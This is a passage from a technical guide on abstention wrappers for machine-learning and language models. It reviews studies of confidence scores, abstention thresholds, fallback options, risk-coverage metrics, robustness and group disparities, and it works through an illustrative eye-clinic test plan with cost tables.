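The two scores were only moderately correlated, and a logistic regression on both usually beat either alone. The improvement mattered most when the limit on the error rate was strict. With Ministral on the biomedical questions, no entropy-based cut-off brought the error rate below 15% at a useful level of coverage, and cut-offs tuned to meet strict limits gave error rates far above them on new questions. Adding the probe brought the error rate much closer to the limit.

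Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off using the observed error rate rather than the upper bound that certification methods use, so some overshoot was likely with any score. The combination also did not reliably improve semantic entropy on the hardest medical set. Still, a builder who relies only on agreement among samples should check how many of the unanimous answers are wrong, a problem that CATWAY's unanimous votes also raised.

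Hedging words are a poor substitute for a score. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.56 on the same scale).

Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may help predict failure. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, but it was chosen from seven ratings after the results were known, so a builder should expect a smaller gain. An effort rating is easy to add, and a builder can test it on the same labelled cases as the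 other scores.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest approach is to state the penalty for a mistake in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer. There is a theoretical reason to expect that the model will still guess when it should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common grading methods teach models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper recommends changing how established benchmarks are scored, because adding new tests for hallucination would leave that incentive in place.

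An explicit penalty changes the sum. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0, answering pays when

p ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.80, the same as the clinic's when refusal is the only alternative to acting. With λ = 100, it is 0.99.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten models with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from a school-level maths set and two much harder collections. The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

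Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the model, using each model's stated confidence as p. These are average scores on the hardest questions for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for penalty size. A model that never answered would score 0.

| Model | The model decides | Outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
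| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule improved the scores of all ten models, but none reached zero, so a wrapper that refused every question would have done better. How well the rule worked depended on how closely a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because it stated only 51% confidence on average and the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

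Moon's tests, published in November, help explain why prompts work so badly. They used 12 saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the threshold, so the model didn't have to calculate it, and said that an abstention would earn that many points out of 100. In half the tests, an extra line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

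| | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had no useful effect in either row. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the model was cautious because the threshold was strict, although it abstained just as often under a loose one. A rate of 93% has little room to rise, but the rates of four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions also moved by no more than 3.4 points.

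Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of questions got patterns of decisions that no fixed estimate of p could produce, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one. Moon also told each model the probability that its own answer was right and asked whether to give it. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this test, but its abstentions on real questions rose by only 3.4 points.

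Larger commercial models may respond more to a stated threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored lower than a policy of never answering. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was at least 10% sure of. A builder can use a prompt to make a model more cautious, but not to set a particular threshold.

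### Applying the threshold in outside code

Code outside the model enforces the threshold exactly. In Moon's version, the model always produces an answer. The wrapper obtains P(True) for that answer and corrects the score using labelled questions, and the code withholds the answer if the corrected score is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Right among those | Answered with outside code | Right among those |
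|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the outside threshold answered more than six times as many questions and scored clearly higher. At 0.75, the difference in score was too small to show which method was better. At 0.9, the outside threshold scored slightly higher, but neither method did much better than never answering.

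The correction in that table used labels from the same pool of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the outside threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of answers and scored worse than never answering. When the datasets were swapped, the correction was only cautious. The clinic could not rely on labels from a public quiz in place of labelled questions from its own patients.

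Correcting P(True) may not require many labelled questions. For one model, OLMo 3, the outside threshold of 0.75 scored worse than never answering when the correction used 100 labelled questions, but better when it used 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little more. Uncorrected P(True) did far worse than any of these.

### Training the model to abstain

Training can teach a model when to decline and also improve its answers, so a fair comparison has to separate the two effects. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong, and corrects five of the remaining wrong answers. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, or 15.7%. An outside filter that withheld the same 30 answers would leave 16 errors in 70, or 22.9%, because a filter cannot correct answers.

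In October, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared outside filters with models trained to abstain, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Each filter had the same coverage as the trained model. One training method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter using semantic entropy and 59.5% for one using token probability. The semantic-entropy filter therefore identified wrong answers about as well as TruthRL did, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better.

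Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and added an external correctness probe. The figures are error rates among accepted answers, averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set.

| Trained method | Its own error rate | Original model with a filter | Accuracy-trained model with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
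| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The combination clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. It also won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, with an average lead of 1.5 percentage points over three versions of the reward. That lead came entirely from the one reasoning model, and TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models. The stronger case for the filter is that the clinic can change its coverage by changing one number, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved TruthRL's coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings.

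Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse, particularly with Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on the newly trained model. A builder should also refit the probe after any update, including one that improves the answers.

In their October paper, Terven and colleagues tested a separate trained verifier on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They generated four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a copy of the model to judge whether each answer was right. On 2,000 new questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage was 30.9% with the verifier and 20.2% with recalibrated P(True), and the error rates were 14.5% and 23.0%. Nearly all the extra coverage came at 0.85, where the P(True) filter released only two answers. At 0.65, both methods released answers to about 40% of the questions, but the error rate was 16.2%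 with the verifier and 23.0% with P(True).

Training the answering model itself gave inconsistent results, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against training in general. The verifier's gains shrank on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it beat the P(True) filter but scored lower than a system that never answers.

Moon also found that trained abstention can fail when the prompt changes. OLMo 3, trained on prompts that stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds fixed this. With either version, though, adding a line that asked for a reply of a few words made the model answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or less. A builder could easily add such a line to save screen space.

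The evidence covers short factual questions and mostly small models, but it consistently supports the same division of work. The builder trains or buys a model for accuracy, fits a score on labelled cases from the actual service, and applies the threshold in code. The prompt should still give the model a fixed reply for abstaining, which the wrapper can treat as a very low score.

### Lost in the Fallback

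Builders often add an action called "other" or "pass to staff" to the list an agent chooses from. The model itself then selects the degraded state. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four typed decision models in October to see whether they choose such an option when they should. Each model has about 4 billion parameters and returns one option from a list instead of free text.

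Every request named all the categories an input could belong to and offered fifteen regular options and a fallback. Xie and colleagues then changed one option, as in this example from TREC, a set of questions sorted into 50 categories.

| "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" | Options | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| First version | "distance", 14 other categories, fallback | "distance" |
| Second version | "mountain", the same 14 categories, fallback | fallback |

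They also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either listing every category it covered or saying that it covered whatever the regular options did not. Given the second version of the Denver question, a model called Intern-Decision chose the fallback when the description was a list and "mountain" when it was an exclusion.

In a separate test, the same model had sorted 329 of 500 TREC questions into the right category. On those 329, with the fallback described by what it excluded, the model chose the right action 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option. When the fallback was the right choice, accuracy fell to 23.1%, so the model often chose the wrong action for questions whose category it could identify.

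Telling a model the category did not fix this. Given the right category for each question, JevK5 made no mistakes when that category had its own option. When the fallback was the right answer, JevK5 chose it in only 71.1% of cases with the list description and 14.8% with the exclusion description. Removing the question and leaving only the category raised the exclusion figure to 50.0%. On another dataset, moving the fallback from first to eleventh among the options reversed which description worked better.

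Some models did much better. Kev handled all four versions of a request correctly for 81% of banking questions. When it received only the category, it was right in both versions at least 98% of the time. But across all models and datasets, the share of inputs handled correctly in all four versions ranged from 18% to 81%, so a builder can't assume a fallback option works without testing it.

Xie and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a fast answer and deferring to a better model. The request gave the expected quality of each and the penalty for waiting, and the right choice followed from simple arithmetic. None of the four models got both cases right in any pair where changing the weight on the penalty changed the right choice. Two of them always chose the fast answer. When the request included the results of the arithmetic, Kev and JevK5 were right every time. Ordinary code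 can do that arithmetic and make the choice.

The same reasoning suggests asking the model only for the category and letting code look up the action, much as CATWAY estimates conditions and applies its cost table in code. The lookup can't depend on wording or on the order of the options. On all 500 TREC questions, Intern-Decision gave these results:

| | Model chooses, fallback as a list | Model chooses, fallback as an exclusion | Code looks up the action |
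|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 51.8% | 21.0% | 65.8% |
| Fallback chosen when not needed | 7.2% | 1.4% | 22.8% |

The lookup was less accurate than direct choice when a question's category had its own option. On these questions, the model was right 80% to 84% of the time when it chose directly, but only 65.8% of the time with the lookup. The lookup sent another 22.8% to the fallback, which mostly wastes a reviewer's time, and 11.4% to a wrong regular option. Sorting a question into one of 50 categories is harder than picking from 16 options, and 35 of the 50 categories led to the fallback, so many misclassified questions ended up there unnecessarily. A service in which almost every request has its own action might therefore do better with direct choice. The lookup is more useful where missing the fallback is the more serious mistake.

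The lookup also needs a category for every request. Every question in the test belonged to one of the 50 categories, so the test did not measure how the lookup handles requests outside them. The code would file such a request under whichever category the model named, so the wrapper needs a domain check to catch it. It still needs a confidence threshold for requests whose category is doubtful.

In a tool call, the lookup determines only which tool to use. If the clinic's assistant correctly identifies a request for an appointment but writes 12 March instead of 21 March, the code will book the wrong day. The code can check that the date exists and that the clinic is open, but only the patient can confirm whether it is the day she asked for. The wrapper should therefore show her the date before it books.

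## Testing the whole wrapper

A wrapper can cost the eye clinic more than sending every picture to the reviewer, even if its domain check meets the false-alarm limit and its cut-off has a valid certificate. The parts interact, because the domain check changes which pictures reach the cut-off, and the reviewer sees only the pictures that both let through. So the builder also has to test how the whole wrapper handled each picture and what those decisions cost.

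### The risk-coverage curve

In the earlier example, ten outputs are ranked by confidence, and those at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cut-off falls by one output at a time.

| Outputs accepted | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk (share of accepted outputs) | 0% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 30% |
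| Share of all ten outputs | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want one number for the whole curve. They commonly use the area under it (AURC), and a lower value is better. Here the AURC is 0.096, the average of the ten selective risks.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to confident mistakes. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted outputs, which is tiny at the top of the ranking. An error at rank 1 makes the first selective risk 100%, the second at least 50% and the third at least 33%. Moving a single error from rank 2 to rank 1 increases its contribution to the area by 52%.

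Their replacement, AUGRC, is the area under the bottom row of the table, which divides by all the inputs instead of the accepted ones. It is the share of all inputs that the wrapper accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible coverage. With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.065. The same move from rank 2 to rank 1 now adds only 12% to the error's contribution. AUGRC also has a simple formula:

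AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

Here a is the model's accuracy, and A is the chance that a randomly chosen right output ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, a is 0.7 and A is 19/21, because the right output ranks above the wrong one in 19 of the 21 possible pairs.

| Ranks of the wrong outputs | Accuracy | A | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
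| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The last two rows show the flaw in AURC. The model in the third row makes fewer errors than the one in the fourth and ranks them better, but its AURC is worse. AUGRC puts the two models in the right order.

This happens with real models too. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a handful of its 446 errors, all made with very high confidence. Traub and colleagues looked at those pictures and found that the objects were ambiguous or the labels were wrong. Mistakes in the test set can therefore make a score's AURC worse.

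AUGRC is the better measure for choosing between scores, but it's a poor basis for approving a wrapper because it averages over every coverage from zero to 100%, and a clinic uses only one. If the clinic acted on only the top tenth of its pictures, a wrong output at rank 1 would matter a great deal, but it would have too little effect on the average. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant. Once the builder has fixed a cut-off, a patient needs to know the selective risk at that point.

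### Telling a better rejector from a better model

Both areas fall when the model gets more accurate, even if its score doesn't help choose what to withhold. Suppose one tool is right on 94% of pictures but scores them at random, so that A is 0.5 and its AUGRC is 0.030. A second tool is right on 80% and ranks its outputs well, with an A of 0.9 and an AUGRC of 0.036. The first tool has the better AUGRC and is better at full coverage, but putting a threshold on its score would achieve nothing.

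A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would reach with the same accuracy. For AURC, the result is called excess AURC, and Traub and colleagues point out that it still depends on accuracy. A correction that is easier to interpret measures how much of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one the score covers. For the first row of the table, a random ranking would give an AUGRC of 0.150 and a perfect one 0.045. The score's AUGRC is 0.065, so it covers 81% of the distance.

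The cleanest solution is to keep the model fixed and change only the rejector. Rubi and Katz (2026) did this in *Selective Prediction Intervals* for models that predict a number and a range. They ranked the test outputs of one trained model by a learned gate, by the width of the range, and by an oracle that knew the actual losses. The gate beat width on all 18 datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap to the oracle. The predictions were the same each time, so a better model can't explain the gain.

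Their results also show that a rejector can be good at catching one kind of failure and bad at another. The width of the range predicted large errors in the central estimate fairly well, with a ranking score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.38 at predicting when the true value would fall outside the range, so withholding the widest ranges mostly threw away ranges that were right. A lorry that uses the upper end of the range to set its distance depends on the range being right, so a tester who counted only errors in the central estimate would have approved the wrong rule for it.

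### The three-state test table

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, sets out a table for testing a two-state wrapper, which sorts outputs by whether they were right or wrong and whether the wrapper kept or omitted them. The table is used to calculate the share of the model's errors that the wrapper omitted and the share of omissions that were errors. A wrapper that omits everything scores 100% on the first measure but badly on the second.

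A three-state wrapper needs another row, because reviewing a picture and turning a patient away have different costs. It also needs another column, because review is less reliable for inputs outside the domain. Suppose the eye clinic tests its wrapper on 1,000 new pictures in its usual mix. The wrapper refuses pictures that break the camera or age rule and those that fail a learned check with a 2% false-alarm rate. It acts on each remaining picture that scores at least 0.933 and sends the others to the reviewer. The scores never fall below the refusal threshold of 0.40. Each cell gives the number of pictures, with their total cost in brackets. The results are invented, and the costs are those used earlier for the clinic.

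| Action | In domain, output right | In domain, output wrong | Outside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 715 (0) | 17 (340) | 4 (80) | 736 (420) |
| Degrade | 161 (161) | 38 (228) | 2 (24) | 201 (413) |
| Refuse | 17 (68) | 2 (8) | 44 (176) | 63 (252) |
| Total | 893 (229) | 57 (576) | 50 (280) | 1,000 (1,085) |

If every output for an outside picture counts as wrong, the tool made 107 errors and the wrapper withheld 86 of them, or 80%. Only a third of the 264 withheld outputs were wrong, but most of the needless interventions carried a small penalty, as 161 of them were reviews at 1 unit each. The other 17 made patients with a usable picture travel elsewhere, which added 68 units in total.

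Testing only the accepted outputs gives a selective risk of 2.9% (21 of 736), but leaves out the wrong results that reach patients through the degraded state. There are 10 or 11 of these, about a third of the total, because the reviewer misses a quarter of the tool's errors on ordinary pictures and about half on unfamiliar ones.

The builder can rerun the same stored scores at other thresholds.

| Act from | Coverage | Wrong outputs used | Selective risk | Reviews | Total cost |
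|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37.7% | 5 | 1.3% | 560 | 1,210 |
| 0.95 | 65.8% | 16 | 2.4% | 279 | 1,088 |
| 0.933 | 73.6% | 21 | 2.9% | 201 | 1,085 |
| 0.80 | 85.9% | 35 | 4.1% | 78 | 1,166 |
| Any score | 93.7% | 61 | 6.5% | 0 | 1,472 |

The cost is lowest at 0.933, as expected in theory if the score is calibrated. A minimum elsewhere would suggest that the calibration is off or that the cost table doesn't match the clinic. But the cost at 0.95 is only 3 units higher, out of more than a thousand, which is far too small a difference to decide between the two. The number of reviews, 201 versus 279 per 1,000 pictures, is a much better basis for choosing.

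To find out which differences are real, the builder can draw 1,000 pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate both costs, then repeat the process several hundred times. Traub and colleagues used 500 such resamples to check that their rankings of scores were stable. If a patient contributed several pictures, the builder should draw patients at random rather than pictures.

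The total cost also depends on the share of pictures from outside the domain. In this test the average cost was 0.85 for a picture in the domain and 5.6 for one outside it. If the outside share rose from a twentieth to a tenth, the total would rise to about 1,320. The builder can work this out from the columns without a new test, provided the extra outside pictures are of the same kinds as before.

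### Simple rivals

A total of 1,085 means little unless compared with the total from a simpler use of the same tool. For the row with confidence alone, suppose that 35 of the 50 outside pictures score at least 0.933.

| Strategy | Wrong outputs used | Reviews | Refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Always act | 107 | 0 | 0 | 2,140 |
| Always degrade | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,835 |
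| Confidence threshold alone | 52 | 220 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Domain check alone | 61 | 0 | 63 | 1,472 |
| Both | 21 | 201 | 63 | 1,085 |

Published comparisons often leave out the third row, in which the reviewer looks at everything. Here, that would beat using the tool without a wrapper, if the clinic had the staff. A wrapper that can't match full review saves the reviewer time but leaves patients worse off.

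Adding the domain check to the confidence threshold saves 540 units. With only the two written rules and no learned check, the total would be 1,153. The rules therefore account for 472 units of the saving and the learned check for 68. Those 68 units come from nine outside pictures that the learned check caught. If the tool had been unsure about two or three more of them, the reviewer would have received them anyway and that saving would have shrunk by a third. The clinic should collect more pictures of the kind the learned check is meant to stop before paying to maintain it.

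### What happens to the score when inputs get worse

These figures all assume that the test pictures resemble those that will arrive in service. There are two ways to test what happens when they don't. One is to fix the coverage, by withholding the least confident 10% whatever their scores, and see whether the ranking still helps. The other is to fix the threshold and see what the deployed wrapper would do.

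In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) kept coverage fixed by withholding the least confident 10% of predictions. They took 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features, and fitted a simple classifier to each on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Withholding raised accuracy on clean pictures, but the gain shrank to nothing as severity rose, and for a few encoders withholding slightly lowered accuracy.

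Part of that decline follows from the drop in accuracy. When accuracy is a, withholding 10% of outputs can raise it by at most a/9, even with a perfect ranking. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, so the largest possible gain fell from 9.3 percentage points to 3.8 and then to 1.7. The study's other measure, excess AURC, rose from 0.038 to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud, but it also depends on accuracy, so neither measure alone shows how much the ranking deteriorated.

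The evidence on overconfidence is stronger. Almost every model became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. About 10% of test pictures, averaged over 15 of the encoders, had a large shift in their features, a wrong answer and a confidence above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would let all of these errors through. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean pictures, did not help. For the encoders trained on Earth imagery, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. A buyer could not avoid the problem by picking the encoder that was best calibrated on clean data either, because the calibration ranking on clean data had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud.

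Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes in the features instead. A learned domain check does this, but they did not test one. In their measurements, the encoders trained on Earth imagery were the most overconfident, and the overall arrangement of their features changed least under corruption. A check built on those features may therefore detect corruption less reliably in the models that most need it. The study used artificial corruptions and did not retrain the encoders.

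In his video study, Ortiz kept the threshold fixed and cut the number of frames given to the model by two-thirds. The error rate among accepted answers hardly changed, and the model's median stated confidence did not change. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, but he is comparing the change in confidence with the cut in frames. A confidence score should track the chance of being right, and the error rate over all answered questions rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. Average stated confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.832 to 0.804.

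The probabilities Ortiz read from the model's output, using a shorter prompt, better support his conclusion. When the model saw only the first half of each clip, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its average probability fell from 0.871 to 0.861. With six frames spread over the whole clip, the average probability rose slightly although accuracy fell by a percentage point.

### When a stricter threshold helps

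Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy. The outputs in any band of scores must be right no more often, on average, than all the outputs above that band. A band that breaks this rule is an inversion, and removing it discards outputs that were right more often than those the wrapper keeps. Doku admits that the theorem is close to a restatement of what confidence should mean. The condition is useful because it is easy to test, since a builder only has to sort labelled cases into bands by score and compare their accuracy.

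The clinic's certification sample contains an inversion, with a lower error rate among some lower-scoring pictures than among higher-scoring ones. Lowering the cut-off from 0.93 to 0.90 increased the number of accepted pictures from 320 to 375, but the number of errors stayed at 11. The 55 additional pictures therefore had no errors, while the original 320 had an error rate of 3.4%. With so few pictures this could be luck, and the builder should check the band between 0.90 and 0.93 in a new sample before worrying about it.

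Abstaining clearly helped in several of Doku's experiments. The gain was largest when sorting 10,000 hospital stays into care pathways. Accuracy rose with each of the five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

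The score works very well here, but the wrapper is still of little practical use because the model is wrong two times in three, which leaves few cases to act on.

His other main test predicted film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For users who were not in the training data, withholding the least certain quarter of predictions steadily lowered the typical error, from 1.057 stars to 1.012. When the model was trained on early ratings and predicted later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with the least certain 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 at 25%. Doku explains that a count of ratings measures how much data the model has, which matters for a new user, but not whether tastes have changed since. Using disagreement among five models trained from different starting points as the score worked better on the same later ratings, lowering the error from 1.024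 to 1.001.

These differences are small, and the paper has a single author, who reports no independent replication. Still, the explanation fits the satellite results, where the score also did not respond to what had changed. It suggests that a tester should first ask what kind of change the clinic expects, and then whether anything in the score would respond to it. An inversion can also have a more ordinary cause, such as the way the score combines its inputs. On one set of advertising data, Doku's hand-weighted score had an inversion, and a logistic regression on the same information removed it.

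### Groups that gain less, or lose

Average results can hide a group of people for whom the wrapper makes things worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for this in five datasets where models tend to rely on a misleading cue. In one, a model checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lung. Doctors usually treat the fluid with a tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has treated yet.

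Raising the threshold improved average accuracy in all five datasets. The worst-served group's accuracy fell steadily in one dataset (hair colour in photographs of celebrities), went up and down in three, including the X-rays, and rose slowly in the fifth, which pairs sentences. In the fifth dataset, withholding half of all outputs raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

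We can write each output's confidence as a positive number if the output is right and a negative number if it is wrong. A threshold removes the outputs near zero and keeps those at both ends. In a group that the model serves badly, the distribution lies further to the left, so a larger share of the remaining outputs are confident errors. Suppose three groups have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, and the wrapper withholds everything within one standard deviation of zero.

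| Accuracy with no wrapper | Share acted on | Accuracy when the wrapper acts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 70% | 38% | 83% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

For the third group, the threshold removes too many correct outputs and lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions of this general shape, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

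The second group's disadvantage is less obvious, because its accuracy rises and the gap to the first group narrows. Jones and colleagues compare each wrapper with an even-handed one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong outputs overall but picks them without regard to group. If the second group makes up a tenth of patients and the first group the rest, the even-handed wrapper would bring the second group's accuracy to 92%, not 83%. The real confidence scores in their experiments also fell well short of this standard. The second group also gets an answer from the tool far less often, a disadvantage that Jones and colleagues leave for later work.

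A wrapper often can't use the natural remedy of setting a separate threshold for each group. Jones and colleagues, for example, define their groups partly by the right answer. A wrapper can detect that a patient has no tube, but not that she has fluid and no tube, because the model is there to determine whether she has fluid. A tester has the right answers and can check such groups, even though the wrapper can't treat them differently.

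Retraining the model with a method called group DRO did work. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstaining, and a higher threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy in all five datasets, at close to the even-handed rate. Small gaps remained for the X-rays and for one set of bird pictures. The method needs group labels in the training data, which many builders don't have. Rubi and Katz also cite 2022 work by Shah and colleagues on fairness constraints for models that predict numbers.

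If a group's accuracy falls as the threshold rises and the model can't be retrained, raising the threshold further won't protect that group. If the wrapper can recognise the group, or a slightly wider one that contains it, the builder should treat those inputs as outside the domain and send them to a person.

### A test plan an assessor could demand

The assessor and the builder should agree on the pass marks before anyone opens the test data. For the clinic, the plan could run as follows.

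1. Freeze the model, both checks, the thresholds and the cost table, and record their versions. If the builder changes any of them after seeing results, the test starts again on new pictures.
2. Collect fresh pictures from the clinic's own patients, enough of them to certify the error limit among accepted outputs. Add outside pictures of several kinds, including at least one kind that the builder never saw. The people who label them must not see the tool's output.
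3. Fill in the three-state table and report its total cost, with a range from resampling patients. Repeat this with the lowest and highest costs that the clinic considers plausible. The wrapper fails if always acting, always degrading or always refusing is cheaper within that range.
4. Run the confidence threshold alone, the written rules alone and the full domain check alone, all with the same model. A part that saves nothing when added to the others should come out.
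5. Check each band of scores for inversions, and have a specialist read the 20 most confident errors. If most of them turn out to be labelling mistakes, correct the labels throughout the test set, not only where the correction helps.
6. Add blur, haze and poor lighting in steps, and include real pictures from another camera with the camera rule switched off. Keep the thresholds fixed. As the tool's error rate climbs, coverage has to fall fast enough to keep the selective risk within its limit. The wrapper fails if it goes on acting at the old rate while its errors multiply.
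7. Report coverage, selective risk, reviews and refusals for each age group, for each sex and for each true diagnosis, at every threshold in the table. The wrapper fails if a stricter threshold lowers accuracy for any group large enough to measure.
8. Send the degraded pictures through the real review route, at the usual pace, and count the errors that the reviewer misses. If the figure is well above one in four, recalculate the cost table and both thresholds, and repeat the test from the first step.

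## Running the wrapper in service

The eye clinic's cost table is based on the reviewer missing one in four of the tool's errors. That figure can change once the wrapper is in service, because reviewers then know that a tool has read the picture and that the wrapper has withheld its answer. Many evaluations of wrappers use decisions that people made without any AI, on the assumption that people would decide the same way after a deferral.

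### How people respond to a withheld output

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real hospital patients who were short of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

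The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for every disease. The other 134 saw only some of the scores and, in place of the rest, a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few right ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to imitate an imperfect wrapper. These are the results for the predictions that the wrapper would withhold:

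| | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in undertreatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

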